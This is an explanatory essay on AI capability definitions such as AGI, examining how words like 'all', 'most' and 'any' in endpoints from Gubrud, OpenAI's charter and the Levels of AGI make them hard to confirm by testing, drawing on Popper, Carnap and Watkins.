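# AI capability definitions that require "all tasks": why they cannot be confirmed and why they shift

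## What a capability endpoint is, and what the word "all" does in it

A capability endpoint is the condition an artificial intelligence (AI) system must meet to reach the top or target level of some definition or scale of ability. Many endpoints can be stated in one sentence. For example, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told the researchers they surveyed that "high-level machine intelligence" exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

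Suppose a laboratory announces that it has built such machines. An outsider could not confirm this by watching a machine draft a contract and then wire a house, because the claim covers every task. A thousand further successes would still leave other tasks untried, but one clear failure would show that the announcement was false.

A capability endpoint can also be a single task. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and included in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, requires only that a machine enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. An observer could check that in a morning, although a strict reader might ask whether one stranger's kitchen is enough or whether the machine must be able to do it in any kitchen.

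### The vocabulary of AI testing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human breadth of ability, though definitions vary. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and that people could use in "essentially any phase of operations" where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, coined the term independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Under the book's definition, a system must be able to solve "a variety of complex problems" and learn to solve new ones. The two earliest uses therefore already differ in scope, since Gubrud's comes close to "all" and a system could meet the book's with much less.

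*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats Bostrom's tentative definition of superintelligence, which requires thinking far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows exceptions but doesn't specify how many.

A benchmark is a fixed, finite set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe a public leaderboard that runs AI systems through nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation, software engineering and customer service. They point out that each benchmark measures a specific skill, such as solving competitive programming problems. A score is direct evidence about the tasks in the benchmark, but any conclusion about other tasks is an inference and can be wrong. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American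 that a machine that scores well on an exam written for people may still be unable to do what a person with that score could do.

The score also depends on how the testers set the system up. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, whether through better prompts, a better harness or further training. Burnell and colleagues concede that if testers measure the whole system, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They would still test the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate.

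### Swans, unicorns and exams

A universal claim is a claim that every member of a class has some property, and an existential claim is a claim that at least one member does. Denying a claim of either kind means making one of the other kind. For example, to deny that all swans are white is to assert that at least one swan is not white.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1959) wrote that no number of white swan sightings justifies the conclusion that all swans are white (*Popper's Deductivism*, an excerpt from *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*). A single black swan refutes that universal claim. Existential claims work the opposite way. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to find one in a particular place leaves open that there is one somewhere else (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*).

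"This machine can do every task" is a universal claim. Its negation, "there is a task this machine cannot do", is an existential claim, so a critic can refute the laboratory's announcement with one good example. Confirming the announcement is much harder, because the laboratory has to show that no such task exists.

How much harder depends on the domain, the class of things that "all" or "every" ranges over. People constantly restrict domains in everyday speech. Florio (2014), in *Unrestricted Quantification*, gives the example "The student knew everything", which can be true of a student who is not omniscient, because "everything" may cover only the facts relevant to the exam. The words don't specify that restriction, so speaker and listener supply it from the situation, and two listeners who imagine different situations will understand the sentence differently.

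A claim about "all" members of a domain is easy to check when the domain is small and fixed. For example, anyone can confirm that every bottle in a crate of twelve is full by looking at each one. The word "all" causes problems when nobody can list the members of the domain, or when the list keeps growing.

### What endpoints range over

An AI capability endpoint usually contains more than one "all", and some of them are implied. The same sentence can refer to all tasks, all the people the system is compared with, all the conditions in which it works and all the ways of using it.

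Tasks are the most visible of these. No computer can do "every task" if the class of tasks is unrestricted. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, notes that such a class includes the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will ever stop, and no algorithm can do that for every program. If an author narrows the class until success becomes possible, Majumdar argues, the restriction "carries all the substantive content". The impossibility argument does not apply to the endpoint in the researchers' survey, which requires only that machines outdo human workers, who cannot solve the halting problem either. The point about restriction still applies, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. Each reader has to decide how much else that excludes, including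 whether it excludes care of the dying or priesthood.

Definitions vary just as much in which people they compare the machine with. Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human", and one expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The objection has some force, because a typical human cannot fly an airliner, so the phrase sets a very low bar for that profession unless it means a typical pilot. Their follow-up question, about superintelligence, used "every human" instead, which includes the best practitioner alive. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which testers could assemble. A system at the 99th percentile of that sample on every ability would match almost anyone in it. They add that even a highly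 representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability, so such a result would call for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Conditions of operation cover cost, time, tools and reliability. In the survey's endpoint, "unaided" and "more cheaply" are such conditions. Majumdar holds that a claim of AGI has no definite content until its author states a budget for computation, memory, practice attempts, elapsed time and outside tools. A system can fail on speed alone, as a self-driving car does when it recognises a hazard too late. The reliability condition is easier to miss, because it depends on what "can" means. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system may produce very different results when testers give it the same task several times. A system that succeeds on one attempt in ten "can" do the task in the sense that a novice archer can hit the target, but an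 employer would usually want it to succeed consistently.

The logic of an "all tasks" claim changes when it allows for different ways of using the system, such as different prompts, harnesses or further training. Suppose a caretaker says that every door in a building opens with some key on a large ring. This claim combines "every" with "some", so one key failing in one door doesn't refute it. A doubter has to find a door that none of the keys open, which means trying every key in it. "For every task, there is some way of using this system that succeeds" has the same form. A failed attempt may mean only that the testers chose a poor prompt, so a counterexample is harder to establish than in the case of the swans.

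With safety thresholds, the universal claim is that a model lacks a capability, rather than that it has one. A safety threshold is a capability level at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires added safeguards. A developer who says a model falls below one because it cannot do some dangerous task is claiming that every way of using the model to do that task fails. An outsider can refute this reassuring claim with one successful attempt.

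### From "all" to "some"

Small differences in wording change what counts as enough evidence. The claim "The system can do all of this office's tasks" could be made about an office whose manager has a complete list of 200 tasks and a clear test for each, or about an office where new tasks keep arriving.

| Wording | With a closed list of 200 tasks | With new tasks always arriving |
|---|---|---|
| all | 200 successes establish it; one failure refutes it | No run of successes establishes it; one failure still refutes it |
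| most (more than half) | 101 successes establish it; 100 failures refute it | A fair sample can support it to a stated probability, once somebody decides how to count tasks |
| many | Nothing settles it until somebody names a number; if the number is 50, then 50 successes establish it and 151 failures refute it | The agreed number of successes establishes it; no run of failures refutes it |
| some (at least one) | One success establishes it; 200 failures refute it | One success still establishes it; no run of failures refutes it |

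"Most" works differently from "all". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantifiers and Quantification* (2014), logicians can rewrite "every material object is extended" as a statement about everything there is, namely that everything is extended if it is a material object. They cannot rewrite "most planets are visible to the naked eye" in this way, since it does not mean that most things are planets and visible. "Most" compares the number of members of a class that have a property with the number that lack it, so somebody has to decide what counts as one member.

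Müller and Bostrom wrote afterwards that it might have been better to specify whether "most human professions" in their question meant most professions or "the professions most working people do". A machine that mastered a fairly short list of very common jobs might meet the second definition but not the first, under which a trade with a few hundred practitioners counts as much as retail sales. Both surveys also used the name "high-level machine intelligence", but one applied it to "most professions" and the other to "every task", so their results are about different endpoints.

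### Definitions, systems and dates

People who argue about whether AGI has arrived are often arguing at once about what the definition requires, whether a particular system meets it, and when some system will meet it.

A definition is a choice that can be more or less clear and useful, but hardly true or false. If it is clear enough, the claim that a particular system meets it is either true or false. A forecast estimates when such a claim will first become true, or how likely that is by a given date. Grace and colleagues separated the definition from the forecast. They stated the endpoint first, then asked respondents for years and probabilities, on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents did not have to judge whether any existing system met the definition. They were also told to think of "feasibility, not adoption", since a machine may be able to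 do a job for years before anyone uses it.

Scientific American reports that Microsoft researchers in 2023 saw "sparks of AGI" in the language model GPT-4, and that some prominent computer scientists thought text-generating models had already achieved AGI. In the same article, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. More test scores would not have resolved this disagreement, because much of it was about what the term requires. Forecasts have the same problem. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in a 2024 interview that he and his listener would probably not agree on the month, or even the year, in which AGI arrived. If he is right, two honest judges could look at the same forecast and the same machines and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

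Endpoints that contain "all" raise two problems, confirmation and drift. Confirming a claim means establishing from finite evidence that it is true, or that it is true to a stated probability, and it is unclear what finite evidence could confirm that a system meets a condition covering every task. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) requires that a definition claiming to be general really be general, and that people be able to assess whether it has been met, since otherwise it is not useful. It is not obvious that any one definition can satisfy both requirements.

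Drift is a change over time in what people take an endpoint to require, whether or not its wording changes. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell writes in Scientific American that people dropped physical tasks from common definitions of AGI once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

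## The "all", "most" and "any" inside the main definitions of AGI

Authors who define AGI rarely write "all tasks". They write "essentially any", "most" or "typically", or give no quantity, so the reader has to work out how many tasks a system must master and which people it must match. Four definitions come up repeatedly: Mark Gubrud's from 1997, the one associated with Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, the one in OpenAI's charter, and the one in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". Rewriting each as an explicit claim makes it easier to see what would count as meeting it.

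### Gubrud: "essentially any phase"

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, described systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Burnell and colleagues quote a version without the words "industrial or military", which broadens the definition to operations of every kind, including those of hospitals and schools.

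The last condition requires the system to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. "Any" means "every" here, and "essentially" allows exceptions without limiting their number. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle.

Near-complete coverage mattered to his argument because he was writing about arms races and feared an arms industry and a military that could run without people, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A production line that needs a person at one stage cannot run faster than that person works, so a system that covered only most phases would have worried him less.

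The set of phases can also shrink. Once ordinary software takes over payroll, that work no longer needs a human intelligence, so a candidate AGI no longer has to show that it can do it. Someone checking the claim in 2026 would need a different list of phases from someone checking it in 1997.

### Legg and Goertzel: from "a variety" to "the cognitive tasks"

The 2007 book by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin sets a much weaker condition, that a system can solve "a variety of complex problems" and learn to solve new ones. As Burnell and colleagues quote it, the definition also requires "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control. Apart from that requirement, the claim is existential, meaning that the system can solve various problems and learn to solve some new ones. It would be universal if "new problems" meant any new problem, but the wording is ambiguous.

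A much stronger wording appears in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reports that Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as a machine able to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do". Here, "the" means all such tasks.

The size of that class depends on what "typically" means. If it refers to what a typical person can do, the class includes holding a conversation and planning a holiday but not diagnosing a rare disease. If it refers to what at least some people routinely do, the class also includes that diagnosis and the specialist work of every profession. Morris and colleagues identify the same two gaps when they ask "what tasks?" and "which people?"

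### OpenAI: "most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Taken literally, this definition requires such systems to outperform humans at more than half of all economically valuable work.

Half of all work is hard to identify, because work has no natural unit. Suppose care work takes up 60% of an economy's working hours and earns 40% of its wages, and office work accounts for the rest. Systems that outperform people at all of the office work and none of the care work would meet the definition if we measured work by wages, but not if we measured it by hours.

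"Humans" is just as open to interpretation. Morris and colleagues think the charter best matches the level on their scale at which a system performs at least as well as 99% of skilled adults. But the charter gives no percentage, and a reader who took "humans" to mean average workers would set a much lower standard. Morris and colleagues also had to guess whether physical work counts. Much manual work is valuable, but they took OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include it.

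Morris and colleagues like the charter's focus on what systems can do and see economic value as a possible measure, but they have two main reservations. First, some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. Second, a system may be able to do a job but produce no economic value because laws or social attitudes prevent its use. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object more broadly that such definitions reduce scientific and social questions to economic ones.

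The wording has varied. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". "Generally" could mean "usually" or "in all respects", and the definition no longer mentions work. OpenAI's *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years, which nobody can estimate without deciding what counts as AGI.

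### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues grade systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems they placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
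| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess) and AlphaGo (the board game Go) |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

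Level 0, below these, is for software without AI, such as a calculator. Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as "Emerging AGI". Those models were Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most tasks. The rating applies only to the models of that time and shouldn't be used to judge those of 2026.

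A general system reaches Level 3 if, on most cognitive tasks, it performs at least as well as 90% of the adults who have the relevant skill. The comparison group therefore changes with the task. For writing in English, it includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a system from scoring well merely because most people never learned the skill, but someone has to decide who counts as skilled. In chess, the median person who knows the rules is much weaker than the median tournament player, and either could serve as the standard for "Competent".

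The required share of tasks is even less certain. Morris and colleagues define the levels by performance on "most" tasks. For practical purposes, they would accept a system that passes the majority of tasks in a suitable benchmark, including new tasks that testers add. They expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and leave the figure to future research. A system that passed 60% of the tasks would satisfy "most" and "majority" but hardly "a very high percentage".

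"Levels of AGI" adds to the confusion with its rule for ruling a system out. It says testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. A handful of such failures would disprove a claim that the system can do all tasks, but not a claim that it can do most of them.

A Level 5 system must do better than every human on most cognitive tasks. Testers can estimate the 90th percentile of a group from a reasonable sample, but a sample cannot rule out that someone outside it would have done better. Burnell and colleagues considered asking a system to match the best score in their human sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

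This matters little for some narrow systems. Chess has ratings and a world champion, so testers know whom a program has to beat. Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at Level 5 because it outperforms the world's top scientists at its one task. But nobody ranks the world's mediators or primary-school teachers, and a general system would have to outperform the best of them too, unless mediation and teaching fell outside "most".

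The top level may also bring in new tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might communicate with animals, for example, and they count this as outperforming all humans. By that reasoning, a machine that could decode only a little birdsong, and did so poorly, would still count as superhuman at that task.

### Five grades of breadth

The Levels have five grades of performance above zero but only two of breadth, since a system is either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that nobody can forecast an AI agent's impact reasonably without knowing how general it is. They propose five grades, above a zero for systems that can do no task in any domain:

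- G.1: one task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related ones
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: "the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains"

AlphaGo gets a G.1 under the new grades and Waymo's self-driving car gets a G.2. Both are narrow under the Levels, so the new grades separate systems at the lower end. They are less useful higher up. ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could also use tools, both get a G.3, because "several domains" can mean anything from two to half of them. A system that had mastered every domain but one would share G.4 with a system that had mastered 51% of them.

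Before anyone can count domains, someone also has to decide how to divide them. Law could be one domain, or tax law and criminal law could be two. Lassiter and Bent observe that Morris and colleagues grade a system by how well it performs, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it by how many tasks it masters and how varied they are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has no equivalent of Morris and colleagues' percentiles, only words such as "mastery" and "successfully".

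At least one definition of generality gives "all" an exact meaning. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent whose domain is every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. But AIXI is uncomputable, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard it as a theoretical benchmark, not something engineers could build.

### What the definitions leave unstated

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that many definitions of AGI read like descriptions but have unstated parameters, which largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort are allowed. The four main definitions leave most of the following questions open.

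- Which tasks? The Levels exclude physical tasks, Gubrud's examples include running a factory, and the charter doesn't specify. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that "general" can describe a system that developers could train for any task or one that can already do many predefined tasks.
- Which humans? Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the objection that people differ too much at any kind of cognitive work for there to be a "human level". The Levels use skilled adults, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult", and Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education. Three authors of the Levels also worked on that last proposal, and the change is a large one. At reading X-rays, the median skilled adult is a trained professional, while the median member of a representative sample has no training at all.
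- With which tools? Morris and colleagues leave this open for the humans in the comparison. They suggest that a self-driving car should compete with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. The question applies to machines too. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory.
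- At what cost? None of the four definitions gives a budget or a time limit, although the endpoint in the survey by Grace and colleagues requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Lassiter and Bent cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that an agent's costs rise dramatically as tasks get harder. A system that is affordable on easy tasks may therefore be too expensive on difficult ones.
- How reliably? Lassiter and Bent describe two ways of scoring a system when testers vary the conditions of each task. One is the average success rate over all the variations. The other gives credit for a task only if the system succeeds on every variation. If a system tries ten variations of each of 100 tasks and fails exactly one variation of each, it scores 90% by the first method and zero by the second.
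- One system or several? Legg and Goertzel describe "a machine", while Gubrud and OpenAI write "systems". If "systems" can share the work, a thousand programs that each excel at one job could together meet the charter's definition, although none of them is general. The difference is like that between a master key and a caretaker's ring of keys. Both open every door, but only the master key does it alone.

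An example from Morris and colleagues shows that a system's rating can depend heavily on how well its users write prompts. They estimated that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was an Expert narrow system, but said it might only be Competent in practice because most users could not write prompts that got the best out of it. As evidence they cited user studies and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sold their prompts.

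Suppose an endpoint requires a system to make images at least as well as 90% of skilled adults. By the estimates in "Levels of AGI", the same model, DALL-E 2, would pass when an expert writes the prompts and fail when an ordinary user does.

These were estimates, not measurements. Morris and colleagues justified the Expert rating by saying that DALL-E 2 made better images than most people can draw, but their scale compares a system with skilled adults, and most people are not skilled at drawing. The rating might have been lower if they had compared DALL-E 2 with working illustrators, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

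Aguilera Briones tried something similar with whole definitions, applying each to the same evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim tested was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance, but not under the Levels or definitions based on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other reviewers might reach different verdicts.

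### A direction without a finish line

A defender of these definitions can accept most of this criticism and still find them useful. Morris and colleagues write that human-level intelligence has been a "north-star goal" for many in the field since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where modern AI research began. People can work towards such a goal without knowing exactly when they will have reached it. Scientific American reports that in the 2024 interview in which Altman doubted that people would agree on AGI's arrival date, he also said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

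One of the six principles behind the Levels is to focus on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues modeled the Levels on those used for driving automation. They intended each level to have its own tests and list of risks, so that policymakers could prepare for the nearer levels without first defining superintelligence.

Rival definitions of AGI also fit on the scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI. Morris and colleagues put that view at Emerging, Legg's definition at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. People who disagree about what counts as AGI could still agree that a system is at Level 2.

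Morris and colleagues also think a few undiscovered failures wouldn't matter much, because at some point the remaining failures would be too specialised or unusual to make a practical difference. Individual humans are generally intelligent, yet none of them performs consistently across all tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the shared word "AGI" makes researchers appear to agree on a goal when they do not, and that poorly specified goals lead to badly designed experiments and claims that nobody can refute. They would replace the single goal with many specific ones. They do credit Morris and colleagues with calling openly for an examination of these disagreements.

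A vague endpoint can set a direction when a new model can do everything the old one could and more, because the new model is then closer to AGI under any of the definitions. But if the new model is better at programming and worse at comforting people, it might be closer to AGI under OpenAI's definition and further away under one that gave more weight to social abilities. Dividing progress into levels doesn't remove this difficulty, because somebody still has to decide which tasks count before assigning a system to a level.

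Some authors deal with the problem by defining AGI themselves. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a 2025 explainer from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Gubrud's definition and OpenAI's and summarises the Levels. It then defines AGI as AI that can take over "the vast majority of non-physical work" with an expert's skill, even on complicated projects that last for months. This definition excludes physical work and indicates roughly how good the system must be, but it does not specify cost or reliability.

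| Definition | What it ranges over | Strength of the quantifier | Main parameters unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Phases of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind | Nearly all ("essentially any") | Number of exceptions, cost, reliability, one system or several |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Complex problems, contexts and new problems | Some ("a variety") | Which problems, how many, tools, cost, reliability |
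| Legg and Goertzel | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | All, by implication | Which tasks, which people, tools, cost, reliability |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Unit of work, which humans, physical work, cost, reliability, one system or several |
| Levels 2 to 4 of Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks; adults with the relevant skill | Most tasks; 50%, 90% or 99% of people | List of tasks, share to pass, who counts as skilled, tools, cost |
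| Level 5 of Morris and colleagues | Non-physical tasks, perhaps including some no human can do; all humans | Most tasks; all people | List of tasks, share to pass, how to identify the best human, tools, cost |
| Grade G.5 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Human cognitive tasks in every domain | All | Which humans, standard of success, tools, cost, reliability |

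## Why a claim about all tasks cannot be confirmed by testing

Suppose that somebody settles everything the main definitions of AGI leave open, such as which people to compare the system with, which tools it may use, what it may cost and how reliable it must be. A laboratory then announces that its system meets the definition on every task. Testing still could not confirm the announcement, for the following reasons:

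1. The endpoint is universal, so a system meets it only by succeeding at every task in the domain.
2. Nobody can list the domain, because it is open-ended or too large.
3. Testers can run only a finite number of tests.
4. No accepted theory carries success on tested tasks over to untested ones.
5. Therefore, no set of test results establishes that the system meets the endpoint.

Random sampling cannot confirm that a system can do all tasks. It can put an upper limit on the share of tasks the system fails, but the claim is false if the system fails even one.

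### Labels, people, lists and theories

A definition of "AGI" can make claims such as "this system is an AGI" impossible to confirm, and people care about those claims. The definition itself does not need to be testable, because it is not a hypothesis. But if the definition of "planet" contained a condition that astronomers could not check with any telescope, they could never establish that Saturn was a planet, even though the word would still have a meaning.

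Others point out that we call people generally intelligent without making them prove that they can do every task, but we don't mean that they can. Majumdar observes that people routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is easy for a machine, and that human abilities suit the environment and culture in which people grow up. We also know from long experience which human abilities go together. An employer who learns that an applicant has run a restaurant can safely assume that she can read a timetable and calm an angry customer. That assumption might be wrong for a machine that had only managed a restaurant's orders and accounts. The comparison with people is a good reason to stop requiring machines to do all tasks, but it doesn't make it any easier to confirm that a machine can do them.

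Testers could check the whole domain if its tasks formed a finite list, as they did for the office with 200 tasks. Trying each of 10,000 tasks 100 times in each of ten settings would take ten million trials, which is expensive but possible.

However, tasks can also be combined. 1,000 basic tasks can form nearly a billion sequences of three different tasks, and a system that can do each task separately may still fail at the sequence. For example, it might translate letters well and negotiate well but lose track of the price when it negotiates through translated letters. The list also goes out of date as new kinds of work appear, and whoever writes it decides how much the announcement means by choosing which tasks to include.

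The most promising objection is that a good theory could make exhaustive testing unnecessary. Physicists do not test every piece of copper wire before concluding that copper conducts electricity, because they know why its structure lets current flow. A calculator is an even closer parallel. Engineers can reason about its circuit to establish that it correctly multiplies any two whole numbers of up to ten digits, even though checking all 10^20 pairs at a billion pairs a second would take about 3,000 years.

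They can do this because they know how the circuit works and have an exact definition of a correct product. Researchers have neither for a large AI model and "every task". They can explain parts of what happens inside such models, but no accepted theory predicts from a model's internal structure which tasks it will fail. Even with such a theory, they would need a definition of success for each task, and an exact one is hard to imagine for comforting a grieving child. The objection could become much stronger if the science improves, at least for tasks such as programming, where people can often specify the right result.

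### Evidence for a universal claim

Scientific laws are also universal claims, so testing cannot confirm them either. Popper concluded that theories are never verifiable, and proposed that a theory should count as scientific if experience could refute it. By that standard, "this system, set up in this way, can do every task" is a scientific hypothesis. Popper also held that a law is more informative the more it rules out, and this claim is bold because it rules out failure at any task.

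But such a hypothesis can survive tests indefinitely without anyone confirming it. As systems improve, critics will find it harder to name a task that the best system fails, and at some point they may have no counterexample left. The laboratory's announcement will then be unrefuted, but more successful tests still would not establish that the system can do all tasks.

Popper conceded that a determined defender can always avoid refutation, for example by changing a definition ad hoc. If the system fails to wire a house, the laboratory could reply that wiring was never a "cognitive" task. Popper proposed a methodological rule that scientists exclude such escapes and expose their hypotheses to refutation in every way they can. For an AI endpoint, this would mean listing the excluded tasks before testing starts.

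Popper denied that there is any such thing as induction, the inference from observed cases to a general theory. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, took a more permissive view in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). He agreed that nobody can verify a universal law, since it has infinitely many instances and we can observe only finitely many of them. But he thought that our confidence in a law can grow gradually as favourable instances accumulate and no unfavourable one turns up. He called this "confirmation", although it falls well short of showing that the law is true, or even that it has a stated probability of being true.

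Carnap saw only a difference of degree between laws and statements about single objects. "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies endless predictions about what further physical and chemical tests would find, and nobody can check them all. A defender of the laboratory might argue that if we can't completely verify even that there is a sheet of paper on the table, it seems unfair to complain that we can't verify AGI.

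The difference of degree is large, however. Carnap noted that a few observations often give us enough certainty for practical purposes. This is true of paper because things that look, fold and burn like paper are hardly ever anything else. We have no comparable experience of machines that draft excellent contracts, so we can't say how often such machines are also good at looking after toddlers.

Carnap also held that accepting a statement is partly a practical decision. Observations support the statement to some degree, but someone has to decide whether that degree is high enough, and no general rule settles this. Two evaluators could therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to accept the laboratory's claim, without either having made a mistake. Carnap was also not sure that degrees of confirmation could be numbers. Perhaps we can only say that one statement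 has more support than another, and for most pairs of statements we cannot say even that. If so, nobody could convert a perfect score on 10,000 tasks into a probability, such as 97%, that the system can do everything.

How successes come about also matters. In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, J. W. N. Watkins, a philosopher at the London School of Economics and a follower of Popper, imagines questioning the keeper of a swannery about the theory that all swans are white. Learning that the keeper has seen hundreds of thousands of white swans is little use unless we also ask whether any swan there was ever another colour. Favourable instances are easy to find. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so even a white swan counts as a favourable instance of the theory about ravens. Watkins concludes that a universal hypothesis gains real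 support only when people try hard to refute it and fail.

On this view, a laboratory's record of a billion completed customer requests is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers mostly bring tasks they expect the system to do well. It would be stronger evidence if sceptical specialists spent a month looking for failures and found none.

Even a determined search can miss a rare failure. Watkins considers a mermaid hidden somewhere in a region. An observer who explores the whole region is certain to find her. One who explores a random tenth of it has a 10% chance, and that chance falls towards zero if the region grows while the explored area stays the same size. The same is true of a single task that a system cannot do. Testers who try 1,000 tasks at random will miss it nine times out of ten if there are 10,000 tasks, and 999 times out of 1,000 if there are a million.

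### When a failed test does not refute the claim either

Many AI endpoints are harder to test than "all swans are white", because developers often mean that for every task, there is some way to use the system that works. This mixed claim combines "every" with "some", like the caretaker's claim that every door opens with some key.

Watkins calls such claims "all-and-some" statements and takes an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel, "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". Dissolving one substance does not show that the rest are soluble, and failing to dissolve a substance in a hundred liquids does not refute the claim, because somebody may later find a solvent that works. Similarly, a tester who sees a system fail at a task with a hundred prompts has not shown that it cannot do the task, because another prompt may succeed.

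Watkins sorts statements by whether observation could verify them, falsify them, both or neither. Here is his classification with AI examples, on the assumption that nobody can list all the tasks or all the ways of using the system:

| Claim | Can tests verify it? | Can tests refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| One of these 20 prompts gets the system to solve this puzzle on its next attempt | Yes | Yes |
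| With this harness, the system can do every task | No | Yes |
| Some way of using the system solves this puzzle | Yes | No |
| For every task, some way of using the system succeeds | No | No |

He compares claims of the last kind to the belief that a house is haunted. Strange noises seem to support the belief, but a quiet night does not count against it, since ghosts are often invisible. Testers can end up reasoning about elicitation in a similar way. If a better harness turns a failure into a success, that looks like evidence that the system could do the task all along, and if the failure persists, it looks as if the testers should have tried harder.

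This reasoning can be honest. The same model often does much better when a skilled person prompts it, as Morris and colleagues noted about the image generator DALL-E 2, and a tester who gives up after one poor prompt has learned little. But a tester can always give this explanation, even when the system cannot do the task.

The mixed claim is still meaningful. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts "gold is insoluble", even though no list of observations contradicts the first statement. Watkins thinks such beliefs can guide research, and that refusing to accept the apparent lessons of experience is sometimes fruitful. An engineer who believes that every task has a harness that will work for it has a reason to keep building harnesses.

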